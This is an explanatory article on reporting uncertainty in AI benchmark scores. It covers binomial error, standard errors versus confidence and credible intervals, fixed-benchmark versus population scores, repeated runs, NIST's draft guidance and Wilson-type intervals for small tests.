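# Uncertainty in evaluation metrics: reporting a distribution instead of a single score

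## What does a single test score leave out?

Developers measure how well a classifier or language model works by running it on a *test set*, a collection of cases with known correct answers. They then compute a *metric*, a number that summarizes how the system's outputs compare with those answers. They usually publish a single value, the *point estimate*, such as 80% accuracy. Another test set of the same kind would have given a somewhat different value, and a second run on the same test set might have too. Statisticians therefore report a range or a distribution of plausible values instead of a single number. People who evaluate AI systems have only partly adopted this practice.

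### Eighty out of a hundred

Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions on a test as a draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions that could have been on it. The score could have been different with another draw, and a single score of 80% doesn't show by how much.

A small simulation gives the answer. Fix the system's success rate over the whole population at exactly 80%. Let a computer put 100 questions to it, each with an 80% chance of a right answer, count the right answers, and do this many thousands of times. The scores settle into the binomial distribution, which gives these shares:

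| Score on 100 new questions | Share of repetitions |
|---|---|
| 70 or lower | 1.1% |
| 71–75 | 12.0% |
| 76–79 | 30.9% |
| exactly 80 | 9.9% |
| 81–84 | 33.2% |
| 85–89 | 12.3% |
| 90 or higher | 0.6% |

The system does not change between repetitions, but it scores exactly 80 only one time in ten, and about one time in four its score differs from 80 by five points or more. A developer whose system scored 76 last month and 84 today may have improved it, or may have drawn a luckier set of 100 questions.

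The simulation starts from a known true rate, but a real evaluator has to infer the true rate from the score. A system with a true rate of 75% scores 80 or better on about 15% of such tests, and a system with a true rate of 85% scores 80 or worse on about 11% of them, so a score of 80 would not be unusual for either system.

The typical error in a test score shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing model evaluations, a 2-point gap between two models is often still within the noise on a benchmark of a few thousand questions.

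### Accuracy and the other metrics

*Accuracy* is the share of cases that the system gets right. For a quiz that may be all anyone wants to know. For a system that sorts cases into two classes, accuracy hides which kind of mistake it makes. Take a spam filter and a test set of 100 emails, 30 of them spam. The *confusion matrix* counts the four possible outcomes:

| | Filter flags the email | Filter lets it through |
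|---|---|---|
| Spam | 18 true positives (TP) | 12 false negatives (FN) |
| Not spam | 8 false positives (FP) | 62 true negatives (TN) |

The common metrics all come from these counts:

- Accuracy is (TP + TN) / all cases = 80/100 = 80%.
- *Precision*, the share of flagged emails that really are spam, is TP / (TP + FP) = 18/26 = 69%.
- *Recall*, the share of the spam that the filter catches, is TP / (TP + FN) = 18/30 = 60%.
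- *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 36/56 = 64%.

A filter that never flagged anything would have 70% accuracy on this test set but zero recall, which is why people also report the other three metrics. However, precision here is calculated from 26 emails and recall from 30, so each varies about twice as much as accuracy from one test sample to the next.

Many classifiers score each case, and the user picks a threshold. A spam filter, for example, flags every email that scores above the threshold. A lower threshold catches more spam but also flags more legitimate mail. The *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* plots recall against the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), at every threshold. The *area under the ROC curve* is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen spam email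 scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, with ties counting half.

### Standard errors, intervals and posteriors

The *standard error* is the standard deviation of an estimate over repetitions of the evaluation. For the simulated scores above, it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points. An evaluator with a single test doesn't know the true rate, so they use the observed share in the same formula.

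A *confidence interval* is a range built by a procedure that contains the true value in a stated share of repetitions, most often 95%. The textbook recipe takes the point estimate plus and minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 72% to 88%. (Better recipes exist, especially for small tests.)

*Coverage* is the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the true value, and it can differ from the stated confidence level. With a true rate of 80% and 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contains the true rate whenever the score is between 72 and 86, which happens in 93% of repetitions.

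Bayesian statistics takes another route. It starts from a *prior*, a distribution over the possible true rates before the test, and updates it with the test results. The outcome is the *posterior*, the distribution of the true value given the prior and the data. A *credible interval* is a range that holds a stated share of the posterior's probability. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, then 80 right answers out of 100 give a 95% credible interval of about 71% to 87%. The posterior also gives direct answers to questions like "how likely is it that the true rate is above 75%?" (About 86%.)

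The two intervals are nearly the same here, but they mean different things. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many test sets, produces intervals containing the true rate 95% of the time. The particular interval from 72% to 88% either contains the true rate or doesn't, and the theory assigns no probability to that. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given this test and this prior. Somebody has to choose the prior, and a reader may reject that choice.

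The computer scientist Ian Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, calls the distinction between confidence and credible intervals "largely irrelevant for practical decision-making", and points out that the two typically converge on large datasets. That seems right for 100 questions and a flat prior. With ten questions, or a prior that strongly favors high or low scores, the two intervals can differ enough that readers need to know which one is reported.

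### Where the uncertainty comes from

The simulation varied only the questions. A printed score can miss the truth for four reasons:

- The test set holds only some of the cases that matter, and another draw of items would have been easier or harder.
- A system that produces its answers partly at random can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next.
- Some cases have no label, meaning that nobody has recorded the correct answer, and those cases may differ from the rest.
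- Some labels are unreliable, because annotators slip or disagree, or because an *AI judge* (a language model that grades the system's outputs) makes mistakes of its own.

Randomness in the answers comes from more than the deliberate sampling of words. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, also lists hardware that does not compute identically every time and randomness in an agent's environment.

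An interval accounts only for the sources of uncertainty included in its calculation. The 4-point standard error above, for instance, does not account for a wrong answer key. Whether an interval should include uncertainty from the draw of items depends on whether the evaluator wants the score on exactly these items (the fixed-benchmark score) or on all cases like them (the population score). *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls these "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy".

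### What evaluators report

Most published benchmarks come with no statement of uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially modified language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences up to 2024. In 16.0% of them, the authors used either uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The 16% figure is a somewhat rough measurement. One primary reviewer coded each paper, and on a random 46 papers that were coded twice, agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That average covers all the review's categorical questions, so agreement on this one may have been better or worse. A language model did the first round of screening, and Bean and colleagues report its F1 as 84% on just 50 hand-labelled articles, with no uncertainty range. These problems are unlikely to turn 16% into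 a majority. The review's scope is a bigger limitation, because it excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review and everything since 2024.

Software may be part of the explanation. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) notes that two industry tools for testing language models, Weights & Biases Weave and promptfoo, offered no uncertainty estimates when he wrote. He adds that a tool he had built earlier drew bar charts without error bars.

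Developers do print error bars more often now, but readers frequently can't tell what the bars are. Arawjo's post goes through current examples:

- Scale AI, a data company that runs public leaderboards, prints each mean with a plus-or-minus figure, which the full leaderboard labels only as a "range".
- Anthropic describes some of its bars as the product of bootstrap sampling within problems. That names a method (recomputing the score on random resamples of the data) without saying whether the bar shows a standard error or an interval, or at what level.
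- Google DeepMind gives accuracy plus or minus a standard error for a multi-agent mathematics system.
- METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, labels its bars as 95% confidence intervals. It was the only such case he had come across.

Epoch AI, a research group that publishes benchmark results, says its main plot shows a "confidence interval of plus and minus one standard error". This description is correct, but the interval's confidence level is about 68%, and readers will probably assume 95%.

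A paper can label its error bars clearly in one sentence. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a benchmark of 615 questions, specifies 95% percentile intervals from 500 bootstrap resamples over questions. Readers can work out from this that the bars include the effect of chance in which questions were sampled, but omit other sources of error, such as any systematic bias in the language model that graded the answers.

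### Why a bar of one standard error misleads

When an estimate follows a normal distribution, it falls within one standard error of the true value about 68% of the time and within 1.96 standard errors 95% of the time. An error bar that extends one standard error each way is therefore about half as wide as a 95% interval and misses the true value nearly a third of the time.

The same holds for the 100-question test without the normal approximation. A score of 80 gets a bar from 76 to 84. If the true rate is 80%, bars computed this way contain it when the score is between 76 and 83, which happens in 68% of repeated draws. On a leaderboard of 20 systems, about six such bars would miss the true rate on average, compared with one if the bars were 95% intervals.

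Comparing error bars by eye makes the problem worse, because two scores can look clearly separated when the gap between them could be due to chance. Suppose two systems are tested on separate sets of questions and their one-standard-error bars just touch. Their scores differ by two standard errors. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that of each score, so the gap is only 1.41 of its own standard errors. Two equally good systems would show a gap at least that large about 16% of the time.

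Bars that show 95% intervals have the opposite problem, so neither kind of bar is a proper test of a difference. When two 95% bars just touch, the corresponding probability is about 0.6%, as Arawjo also notes, so the difference can be well beyond chance even if the bars overlap a little.

Standard errors are still useful. They are compact, and if the test set is large, a reader can get an approximate 95% interval by adding and subtracting twice the standard error. Arawjo warns that this approximation works badly with fewer than about 30 items. He wants developers to keep reporting standard errors as numbers, but he objects to drawing them as bars.

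*Benchmark Health Index* (2026) reproduces a conference's checklist for authors, which is more permissive. Under the checklist, authors may use error bars of one standard error if they say so. They should also state which sources of variation the bars capture, how they calculated the bars, and whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. They should avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as an error rate below zero.

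Allowing any type of error bar is defensible if the type is labelled, because readers can easily convert one type to another. An unlabelled "±3" could be a 95% interval 6 points wide or a standard error, which would imply a 95% interval nearly 12 points wide, and the reader can't tell which. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a proposed reporting standard for language models in software engineering, goes further and requires a confidence interval with its level for every primary indicator. It also calls for the number of runs and the sampling procedure, because readers need both to judge how the interval was produced.

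Better labels won't prevent every misreading. Arawjo cites a 2005 paper by Sarah Belia and colleagues titled "Researchers Misunderstand Confidence Intervals and Standard Error Bars". Part of the problem may be the bar's hard edge, which can lead people to treat values outside it as ruled out. In experiments from 2014, Michael Correll and Michael Gleicher found that viewers drew more accurate conclusions from gradient plots, where the colour is solid across the 95% interval and fades beyond it. Arawjo's post adapts the idea to AI evaluations, with full colour inside the 95% interval, 20% opacity at the edge of the 99% interval and 2% at the edge of the 99.9% interval.

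### The NIST draft

In January 2026, NIST released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, voluntary guidelines for anyone who runs automated benchmarks on language models. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments until March 31. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST recommends quantifying uncertainty "through confidence intervals or standard errors".

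*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton University researchers, quotes NIST's draft at several points. NIST distinguishes two sources of variation that add together: randomness in the model's completions and the hypothetical sampling of test items. It cautions that an analysis may not account for other factors, such as prompt format, that can shift results randomly or systematically. It tells evaluators to consider publishing item-level results along with the aggregate, and to qualify their claims. It calls releasing transcripts of the model's runs an "emerging" practice.

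The Princeton researchers support most of this but want NIST to also recommend reporting how much results vary from run to run on each task. They argue that an agent that always fails the same tasks can have the same mean and standard error as one that fails unpredictably on different tasks each time, although only the first kind of failure allows a targeted fix. They also want reports to include worst-case outcomes, since a badly formatted answer and a deleted database count as the same failure in an average.

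NIST does not appear to have finalised NIST AI 800-2 by early December 2026. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). That guide builds on NIST AI 800-2 but still links to the initial public draft. In September, Arawjo was still describing NIST's guidelines as "proposed". The network's guide is not a substitute, because it leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope.

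## Is the uncertainty about this test set or about all cases like it?

The fixed-benchmark score is the average over endless runs on exactly these test items, and the population score is the average over all cases like them. Both have the same point estimate, the share of right answers, but the distributions around that estimate differ, sometimes by a lot.

Imagine a system that always solves 250 of a benchmark's 500 questions and never solves the other 250. Every run scores 50%, so the fixed-benchmark score is exactly 50%. If the system can solve half of all questions from the same source, the number it can solve in a new sample of 500 will vary around 250 with a standard deviation of about 11 questions, or √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 2.2 percentage points. The estimate of the population score therefore has a standard error of 2.2 points and a 95% interval from about 46% to 54%.

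### How the variance splits

Give each question a success probability p, the share of endless runs in which the system would get it right. Draw one question at random and run the system on it once. The result is 1 or 0, with mean μ (the population score) and variance μ(1 − μ). The *law of total variance* splits that variance into two parts, where E stands for an average over the population of questions:

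μ(1 − μ) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

This follows from writing μ(1 − μ) as μ − μ², then adding and subtracting E[p²], which gives (E[p²] − μ²) + (μ − E[p²]). The first term is Var(p), the *between-question variance*, which exists because some questions are harder for the system than others. The second term is the average of p(1 − p), the *within-question variance*, which exists because the system may answer the same question differently on different runs.

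Averaging K answers to each question divides the within-question variance by K and leaves the between-question variance alone. Averaging over n questions divides everything by n. That gives Miller's standard error for the population score:

SE (population) = √[ (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / K) / n ]

A repeat of the evaluation on the same questions would not change the questions, so the between-question variance drops out of the standard error for the fixed-benchmark score:

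SE (fixed benchmark) = √[ average of p(1 − p) over these questions / (nK) ]

Here are three systems that all have a true score of 50%, each tested on 500 questions. The standard errors are in percentage points.

| System | Population, 1 run | Population, 10 runs | Fixed benchmark, 1 run | Fixed benchmark, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves half the questions, never the rest | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
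| Has success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Has a 50% chance on every question | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

With one run per question, the population standard error is 2.2 points for all three systems, and the evaluator can calculate it from the score alone. But the evaluator needs at least two runs per question to tell whether the fixed-benchmark standard error is 0 or 2.2, because a single answer doesn't show whether the system would answer differently next time.

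With several runs, the evaluator can estimate the population standard error without separating the two variances. Miller averages the K scores for each question, takes the standard deviation of the n averages, and divides it by √n.

Each extra run reduces the variance of the population score by less than the one before. For the evenly spread system, Miller calculates that going from one answer per question to two cuts the variance by a third, and going to four cuts it by half. No number of runs could cut it by more than two thirds. Adding questions would shrink both parts of the variance.

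If the answer is a single token and the model does no reasoning first, the evaluator can read the probability of the right answer directly from the model's output, which eliminates the within-question variance.

Miller advises against lowering the model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, to reduce noise. On a true/false test at temperature zero, the evenly spread system always gives its more likely answer, so each success probability rounds to 0 or 1 and the system becomes the one in the table's top row. This removes the fixed-benchmark noise but raises the smallest population standard error that repetition can reach from 1.3 points to 2.2. It may also change the score, which rises from 67% to 75% if the success probabilities are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1.

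### What goes wrong when evaluators pool repeated runs

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions five times each and computes a binomial interval for the score as if the 500 answers were independent. The interval is too narrow for the population score, because the evaluator has seen only 100 questions, and too wide for the fixed-benchmark score, because it counts stable differences in difficulty as noise. Both errors occur whenever questions differ in difficulty, but their size depends on the benchmark.

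Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the size on one benchmark. They ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the site LeetCode, five times each, and LeetCode's own judge marked the programs. They left two models out of the summary figures because their settings were inconsistent or not controllable. For the median of the other 14, the pooled 95% interval was 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the same 99 problems. These are the widths for three of the models, in percentage points:

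| Model | Pooled runs | New problems | Same 99 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.6 | 18.2 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.9 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 8.4 | 18.6 | 1.9 |

Zhou and colleagues also simulated data resembling three of their models, so that they knew the true scores. The nominal 95% pooled interval contained the population score in only 60% to 72% of the simulated datasets, but contained the fixed-benchmark score in at least 99.6%.

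The errors are this large because the models were so consistent. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for 80% of the problems. This consistency also limits how much repeated runs can narrow the interval for the population score. Compared with a single run, infinitely many runs would narrow it by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model that varied most. The reduction in Miller's evenly spread example is 42%, which is optimistic for a benchmark like this one.

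Is it better to spend money on more runs or more problems? If a new problem costs c_p and one run costs c_g, the most precise number of runs per problem on a fixed budget is

K = √[ (within-question variance / between-question variance) × (c_p / c_g) ]

With the typical variances in this experiment, a second run per problem is worthwhile only when adding a new problem takes more than about 3.5 times the resources of a run. Five runs per problem are optimal when it takes about 88 times the resources, which could be realistic for a fresh, carefully checked programming problem. But Zhou and colleagues think a stronger reason to repeat runs than precision is that two or three runs let an evaluator estimate the two variances, which a single run doesn't, and so give an interval for the fixed benchmark.

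The factor of two may not hold for other benchmarks. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3, whereas researchers who sample many programs per problem commonly use 0.6 to 1.0, and higher temperatures usually produce more variation between runs. Repeated runs would also average away more variation on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty.

### NIST's statistical model

The terms "benchmark accuracy" (fixed-benchmark score) and "generalized accuracy" (population score) come from NIST AI 800-3, a February 2026 report that is separate from the draft guidelines in NIST AI 800-2. NIST tested the report's methods on simulated data and on 22 leading language models, using three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages).

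NIST compared plain averages with a *generalized linear mixed model*, a kind of regression that statisticians have long used in other fields. In its simplest form, the model for system j on question i is

log[ p / (1 − p) ] = ability of system j − difficulty of question i

The left side is the log-odds of a right answer. The difficulties are random draws, usually from a normal distribution. Fitting the model to all the systems' answers estimates the abilities and the spread of difficulties together. To get a population score, the analyst averages the predicted p over the whole distribution of difficulties, so the score also covers questions that nobody has written.

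*New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, describes the results on GPQA-Diamond. The usual standard error, which is the standard deviation of the question results divided by √n, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but much too wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Running more trials per question narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy, and the mixed model narrowed them further, while the point estimates barely moved. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so it is well supported that one model beats the other on GPQA-Diamond, but not that it does so on similar questions in general.

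The extra precision comes from extra assumptions. A model of this kind typically assumes that the difficulties follow the chosen distribution, and that a question that is hard for one system is about as hard for the others. A question that one system saw in training would break the second assumption. NIST claims good results only when the model is well specified, and notes that analysts can check some of the assumptions against the data. A plain average needs no such check, so it remains a reasonable default for a large benchmark. *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, a short guide to NIST's report, lists the cases where NIST's authors recommend the mixed model, including benchmarks that aren't very large, evaluations of many models, and studies of where the variation comes from.

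NIST compares two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%: "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the Penguins task, the models' performance varied less from run to run but more from question to question. Repeated runs would therefore improve the precision of the Formal Fallacies score more, even though the average scores are similar.

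NIST also estimated how hard each GPQA-Diamond question was for the models. Chemistry questions were particularly hard, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to these estimates. Either different questions are hard for people and for language models, or the labels are poor.

### Bayesian intervals for repeated answers

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose a Bayesian treatment of repeated answers. (Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.) They start with a flat prior on each question's success probability. If the system gets a question right c times in K runs, the posterior for that question is a beta distribution with mean m = (c + 1)/(K + 2). For the whole benchmark:

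- The posterior mean is the average of m over the n questions.
- The posterior variance is the sum of m(1 − m)/(K + 3) over the questions, divided by n².

These formulas are exact and need no simulation. A more general version handles partial credit and other graded answers.

The resulting credible interval is for the model's score on the fixed benchmark. Hariri and colleagues define the true value as the score a model would approach with unlimited runs on the same questions, so the interval shrinks towards zero width as runs are added, however few questions there are. Suppose a model always solves the same 24 of 30 competition problems. After 80 runs, the posterior standard deviation is 0.2 points, but the standard error of its population score is 7.3 points. A reader who used the credible interval to predict the model's score on next year's competition would greatly underestimate the uncertainty.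 Hariri and colleagues caution that their method doesn't fix dataset bias or distribution shift.

Independent flat priors on 500 questions amount to a strong belief that the benchmark average is near 50%, give or take 1.3 points, even though each prior looks neutral on its own. After K runs, the posterior mean is (K × score + 1)/(K + 2), so a score of 80% over ten runs becomes 75%. If the system always solves 400 of the 500 questions and never solves the rest, the 95% credible interval after ten runs is 74.3% to 75.7%, which excludes the true value of 80%.

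Hariri and colleagues prove that the formula preserves the ranking of models that have had equally many runs. They also give a scaling factor that converts the posterior standard deviation into one for the plain average. In the example, multiplying by 12/10 and centring on the observed score gives an interval of 79.2% to 80.8%. This rescaled interval seems clearly preferable for reporting a score.

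### Guaranteed coverage on a fixed benchmark

Averages are easier to estimate than some other quantities an evaluator may want, such as the share of problems a model solves at least half the time or the share it can ever solve. The obvious method, treating each problem's observed success rate as its true rate, can give badly wrong estimates of these shares. For example, a model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries on average has a 72% chance of failing 32 times in a row, which would make the problem look impossible for it.

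Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, constructs intervals for such quantities. Their coverage is at least 95% for any number of problems, any number of runs and any success probabilities, provided that the runs are independent. The method works like this:

1. For a range of values of k, count the share of problems with at least k right answers.
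2. Take a candidate distribution of success probabilities. Calculate the shares that it predicts, and how much they would vary if the same problems were run again.
3. Keep every candidate whose predictions are close enough to the observed shares.
4. Report the smallest and largest value of the target among the candidates that remain.

Step 2 is new. Older methods calculate the variation as if each repetition used fresh problems, which greatly overestimates it when most success probabilities are close to 0 or 1. In Ye's extreme case, the system at the start of this section, the fresh-problem variance is as large as it can be and the fixed-benchmark variance is zero. Real data can come close to this. On a distribution fitted to 1,022 pairs of models and problems, with 128 runs each, the fixed-benchmark variance was typically about 6% of the fresh-problem variance. Ye cites Zhou and colleagues'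 factor-of-two result as the same effect in ordinary accuracy.

In Ye's simulations, the obvious method combined with a bootstrap over problems produced intervals that contained the true value too rarely in 41 of 135 settings, mostly those with only 32 runs. Ye's own intervals always contained the true value, but they are very conservative. On a benchmark of 30 problems, they were 32 to 39 points wide for a quantity close to the share of problems the model can ever solve.

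Ye also applied the method to two versions of a small reasoning model, using 128 answers to each of 1,060 mathematics problems. The version with additional reinforcement learning solved between 67% and 72% of the problems at least half the time, compared with 57% to 65% for the original. The interval for the share of problems the original could *ever* solve was 89% to 100%. More runs might raise the lower end, but the upper end will stay at or near 100% as long as some problem remains unsolved, because the model could still have a tiny chance of solving it.

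The method loses its advantage when the goal is to estimate performance on all problems like those in the test set. Ye had to widen the intervals to account for which problems were sampled, and they came out about twice as wide as those from an existing method designed for that purpose.

### Running only part of a benchmark

Large benchmarks are expensive to run, so an evaluator might use a random 100 of 500 questions. If the target is the score on all 500, the evaluator already has a fifth of the results. Survey statisticians account for this with the *finite-population correction*, which multiplies the standard error by √(1 − share sampled), here √0.8 = 0.89. For a system that never changes its answers and scores 80% on the 100 questions, the standard error falls from 4.0 points to 3.6. The correction does not apply when estimating the population score, because 100 questions are a negligible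 share of an unlimited supply.

If answers vary between runs, the correction applies only to the between-question variance. With m questions out of n, and K runs of each:

SE (full benchmark) = √[ ((1 − m/n) × Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / K) / m ]

This gives 4.8 points for the evenly spread system with one run of each question. Applying the discount to everything would give 4.5, which is too small because one answer to a question is not enough to tell how often the system would get it right.

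This formula reduces to the fixed-benchmark formula when the evaluator runs every question, because m/n is then 1 and the between-question variance term disappears. If the benchmark is infinitely large, m/n is 0 and the formula becomes Miller's formula for the population.

All of this requires a random sample of questions. The first 100 questions in the file are not a random sample if the file is sorted by topic or difficulty.

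### Which target is the right one?

Ye considers the fixed-benchmark score the right target when the benchmark is itself of interest, such as when reporting performance on a published test, comparing two models on the same problems (where shared difficulty cancels out), or auditing a complete collection such as an item bank. The population score is right when the problems stand in for a wider set of tasks. NIST lets evaluators choose and asks only that they state their choice, but notes that they often want to make the broader claim.

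The main objection to the population score is that nobody drew the questions from a population. Miller himself calls the population "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". Zhou and colleagues took the 100 newest public LeetCode problems that were free to access, and later dropped one. They describe this set as a census of one time window rather than a random draw, and call the population reading "an idealisation". The standard error does not account for the possibility that next month's problems will be harder. It can also be too large, since a benchmark with balanced topics may vary less than a random draw would.

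This objection is correct, but the fixed-benchmark interval still isn't a good substitute. People read a score on 99 LeetCode problems to judge how well a model programs, and an interval that ignores the choice of problems is usually much too narrow for that. The population interval at least shows how far the score could move with new questions from the same source, which is the mildest kind of change. A different kind of question could move the score further, and an evaluator can only find out how far by testing on such questions.

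An evaluator with two or more runs per question can report both uncertainties. For example, GPT-4.1 scored 59.6%, and the variances that Zhou and colleagues published imply a standard error of 1.0 percentage points for these 99 problems and 4.5 points for problems like them.

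## How wide should the interval around an accuracy be?

For a single accuracy, the *Wilson interval* is a good default. It needs only the number of right answers and the number of questions, and it still works when a system gets everything right. The textbook interval, which is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is nearly the same on a large test with plenty of both right and wrong answers. On a small test, or when the accuracy is close to 0 or 100%, the textbook interval can miss the true accuracy far more than 5% of the time.

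In the simplest case, one system answers n questions once each, the questions are an independent random sample, and every answer is right or wrong. The number of right answers, x, then follows a binomial distribution, no matter how much the questions differ in difficulty. The observed score, s = x/n, estimates the population score μ.

### The Gaussian interval

Each answer counts as 1 or 0, with mean μ and variance μ(1 − μ). By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results is approximately normal. In about 95% of tests, therefore, the score lands within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy:

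|s − μ| ≤ z √[ μ(1 − μ) / n ], with z = 1.96

Putting the score in place of the unknown μ under the root gives the textbook or *Gaussian interval*, which statisticians usually call the Wald interval:

s ± z √[ s(1 − s) / n ]

The substitution works poorly near 0% and 100%. A system that scores close to 100% by luck also gets a small standard error, so the interval is narrowest when the score is most inflated. With 19 right answers out of 20, the interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%. With 20 out of 20, s(1 − s) is zero, so the interval has no width.

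Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem), show both problems in real results from a 20-question test of tool use. They point out that small tests are becoming more common because expert-written questions are expensive. Developers also split large benchmarks into small ones when they report scores by category. FrontierMath, a benchmark of about 300 research-level mathematics problems, has 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

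### Three alternatives

The Wilson interval uses the same inequality as the Gaussian one but leaves μ under the root. It contains every value of μ for which the observed score would be within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that μ. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in μ, and its two solutions are the limits:

[ x + z²/2 ± z √( n s(1 − s) + z²/4 ) ] / (n + z²)

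Since z² is about 4, the midpoint is roughly the score after adding two right and two wrong answers to the data. This pulls the interval towards 50%, but less so as n grows. To compute the *Agresti–Coull interval*, you add these four answers and then apply the Gaussian formula.

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses the binomial distribution directly instead of the normal approximation. For a system that got x questions right, the lower limit is the accuracy at which it would get x or more right only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the accuracy at which it would get x or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. Coverage is never below 95% and is usually higher, because x must be a whole number, so the tail probabilities rarely equal exactly 2.5%.

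The Bayesian interval starts from a prior for μ. The convenient choice is a *beta distribution*, written Beta(a, b), which acts like a right answers and b wrong answers seen before the test. After the test, the posterior is

Beta(a + x, b + n − x)

The 95% credible interval usually runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the posterior distribution. With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), 80 correct answers out of 100 give a posterior mean of 81/102, or 79.4%. This single prior on the overall accuracy moves the estimate much less than a separate flat prior on every question would.

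Clopper–Pearson limits are also percentiles of beta distributions. The lower limit comes from Beta(x, n − x + 1), as if the evaluator had added one wrong answer, and the upper limit from Beta(x + 1, n − x), as if they had added one right answer. Each limit has its own prior that pushes it outward, which also explains why the interval is wide.

Here are the 95% intervals for two test results:

| Method | 80 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
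|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 72.2% to 87.8% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 71.1% to 86.7% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 70.8% to 87.3% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 71.1% to 86.6% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

For 80 correct out of 100, the choice of method hardly matters. The Wilson interval is slightly narrower than the Gaussian one (15.5 points against 15.7), and its center is about a point lower. The narrower width is typical. Brown, Cai and DasGupta found in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (2002) that most of the alternatives they studied are shorter on average than the Gaussian interval, except when the true accuracy is near 0 or 1. The exception was Agresti–Coull, which was always the longest of the five methods they compared.

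When a system answers 20 of 20 questions correctly, the lower limits of the 95% intervals can be checked by hand. The Clopper–Pearson limit is the accuracy μ that solves μ²⁰ = 0.025, which is 83.2%. The Wilson limit is n/(n + z²) = 20/23.84, or 83.9%. A system with a true accuracy of 83.9% has a standard error of 8.2 points on 20 questions, so a perfect score is 1.96 standard errors above its true accuracy, the largest distance the Wilson interval allows.

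### What the simulations found

Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated evaluations, where they knew the true accuracy:

1. They drew 100 true accuracies from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.
2. For each one, they generated 200 test results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. That makes 80,000 simulated tests.
3. For every test, they calculated intervals by each method at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%.
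4. They counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy.

They repeated all of this with five random seeds, and coverage varied by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

The Gaussian interval contained the true accuracy less often than it should have, and the shortfall was largest on the smallest tests. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval had 92.5% coverage. The bootstrap interval's coverage was also too low. The Wilson and uniform-prior Bayesian intervals stayed close to the nominal level at all four test sizes, and the Clopper–Pearson interval was too wide. At the same actual coverage, the Gaussian interval was also wider than the intervals from the better methods.

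Much of the Gaussian interval's shortfall in coverage comes from tests where the system scores 0 or 100%, because the interval then has zero width. If every true accuracy is equally likely, so is every number of right answers from 0 to n, and a system scores 0 or 100% in 2 out of n + 1 tests. That is half of all tests with three questions, 18% with ten, 6% with 30 and 2% with 100. A zero-width interval never contains the true value here, so with three questions the Gaussian interval can't have more than 50% coverage at any confidence level. With 100 questions, zero-width intervals account for 2 of the 7.5 percentage points of misses.

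The simulation gives the Bayesian method an unfair advantage, because the true accuracies come from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. Given any test result, the true accuracy then has a 95% posterior probability of lying in the credible interval, so coverage averaged over all test results is guaranteed to be 95%. The good Bayesian curve therefore shows that the code works, but it isn't evidence that the method works when the prior is wrong. The Wilson interval had no such guarantee, so its good coverage is more informative.

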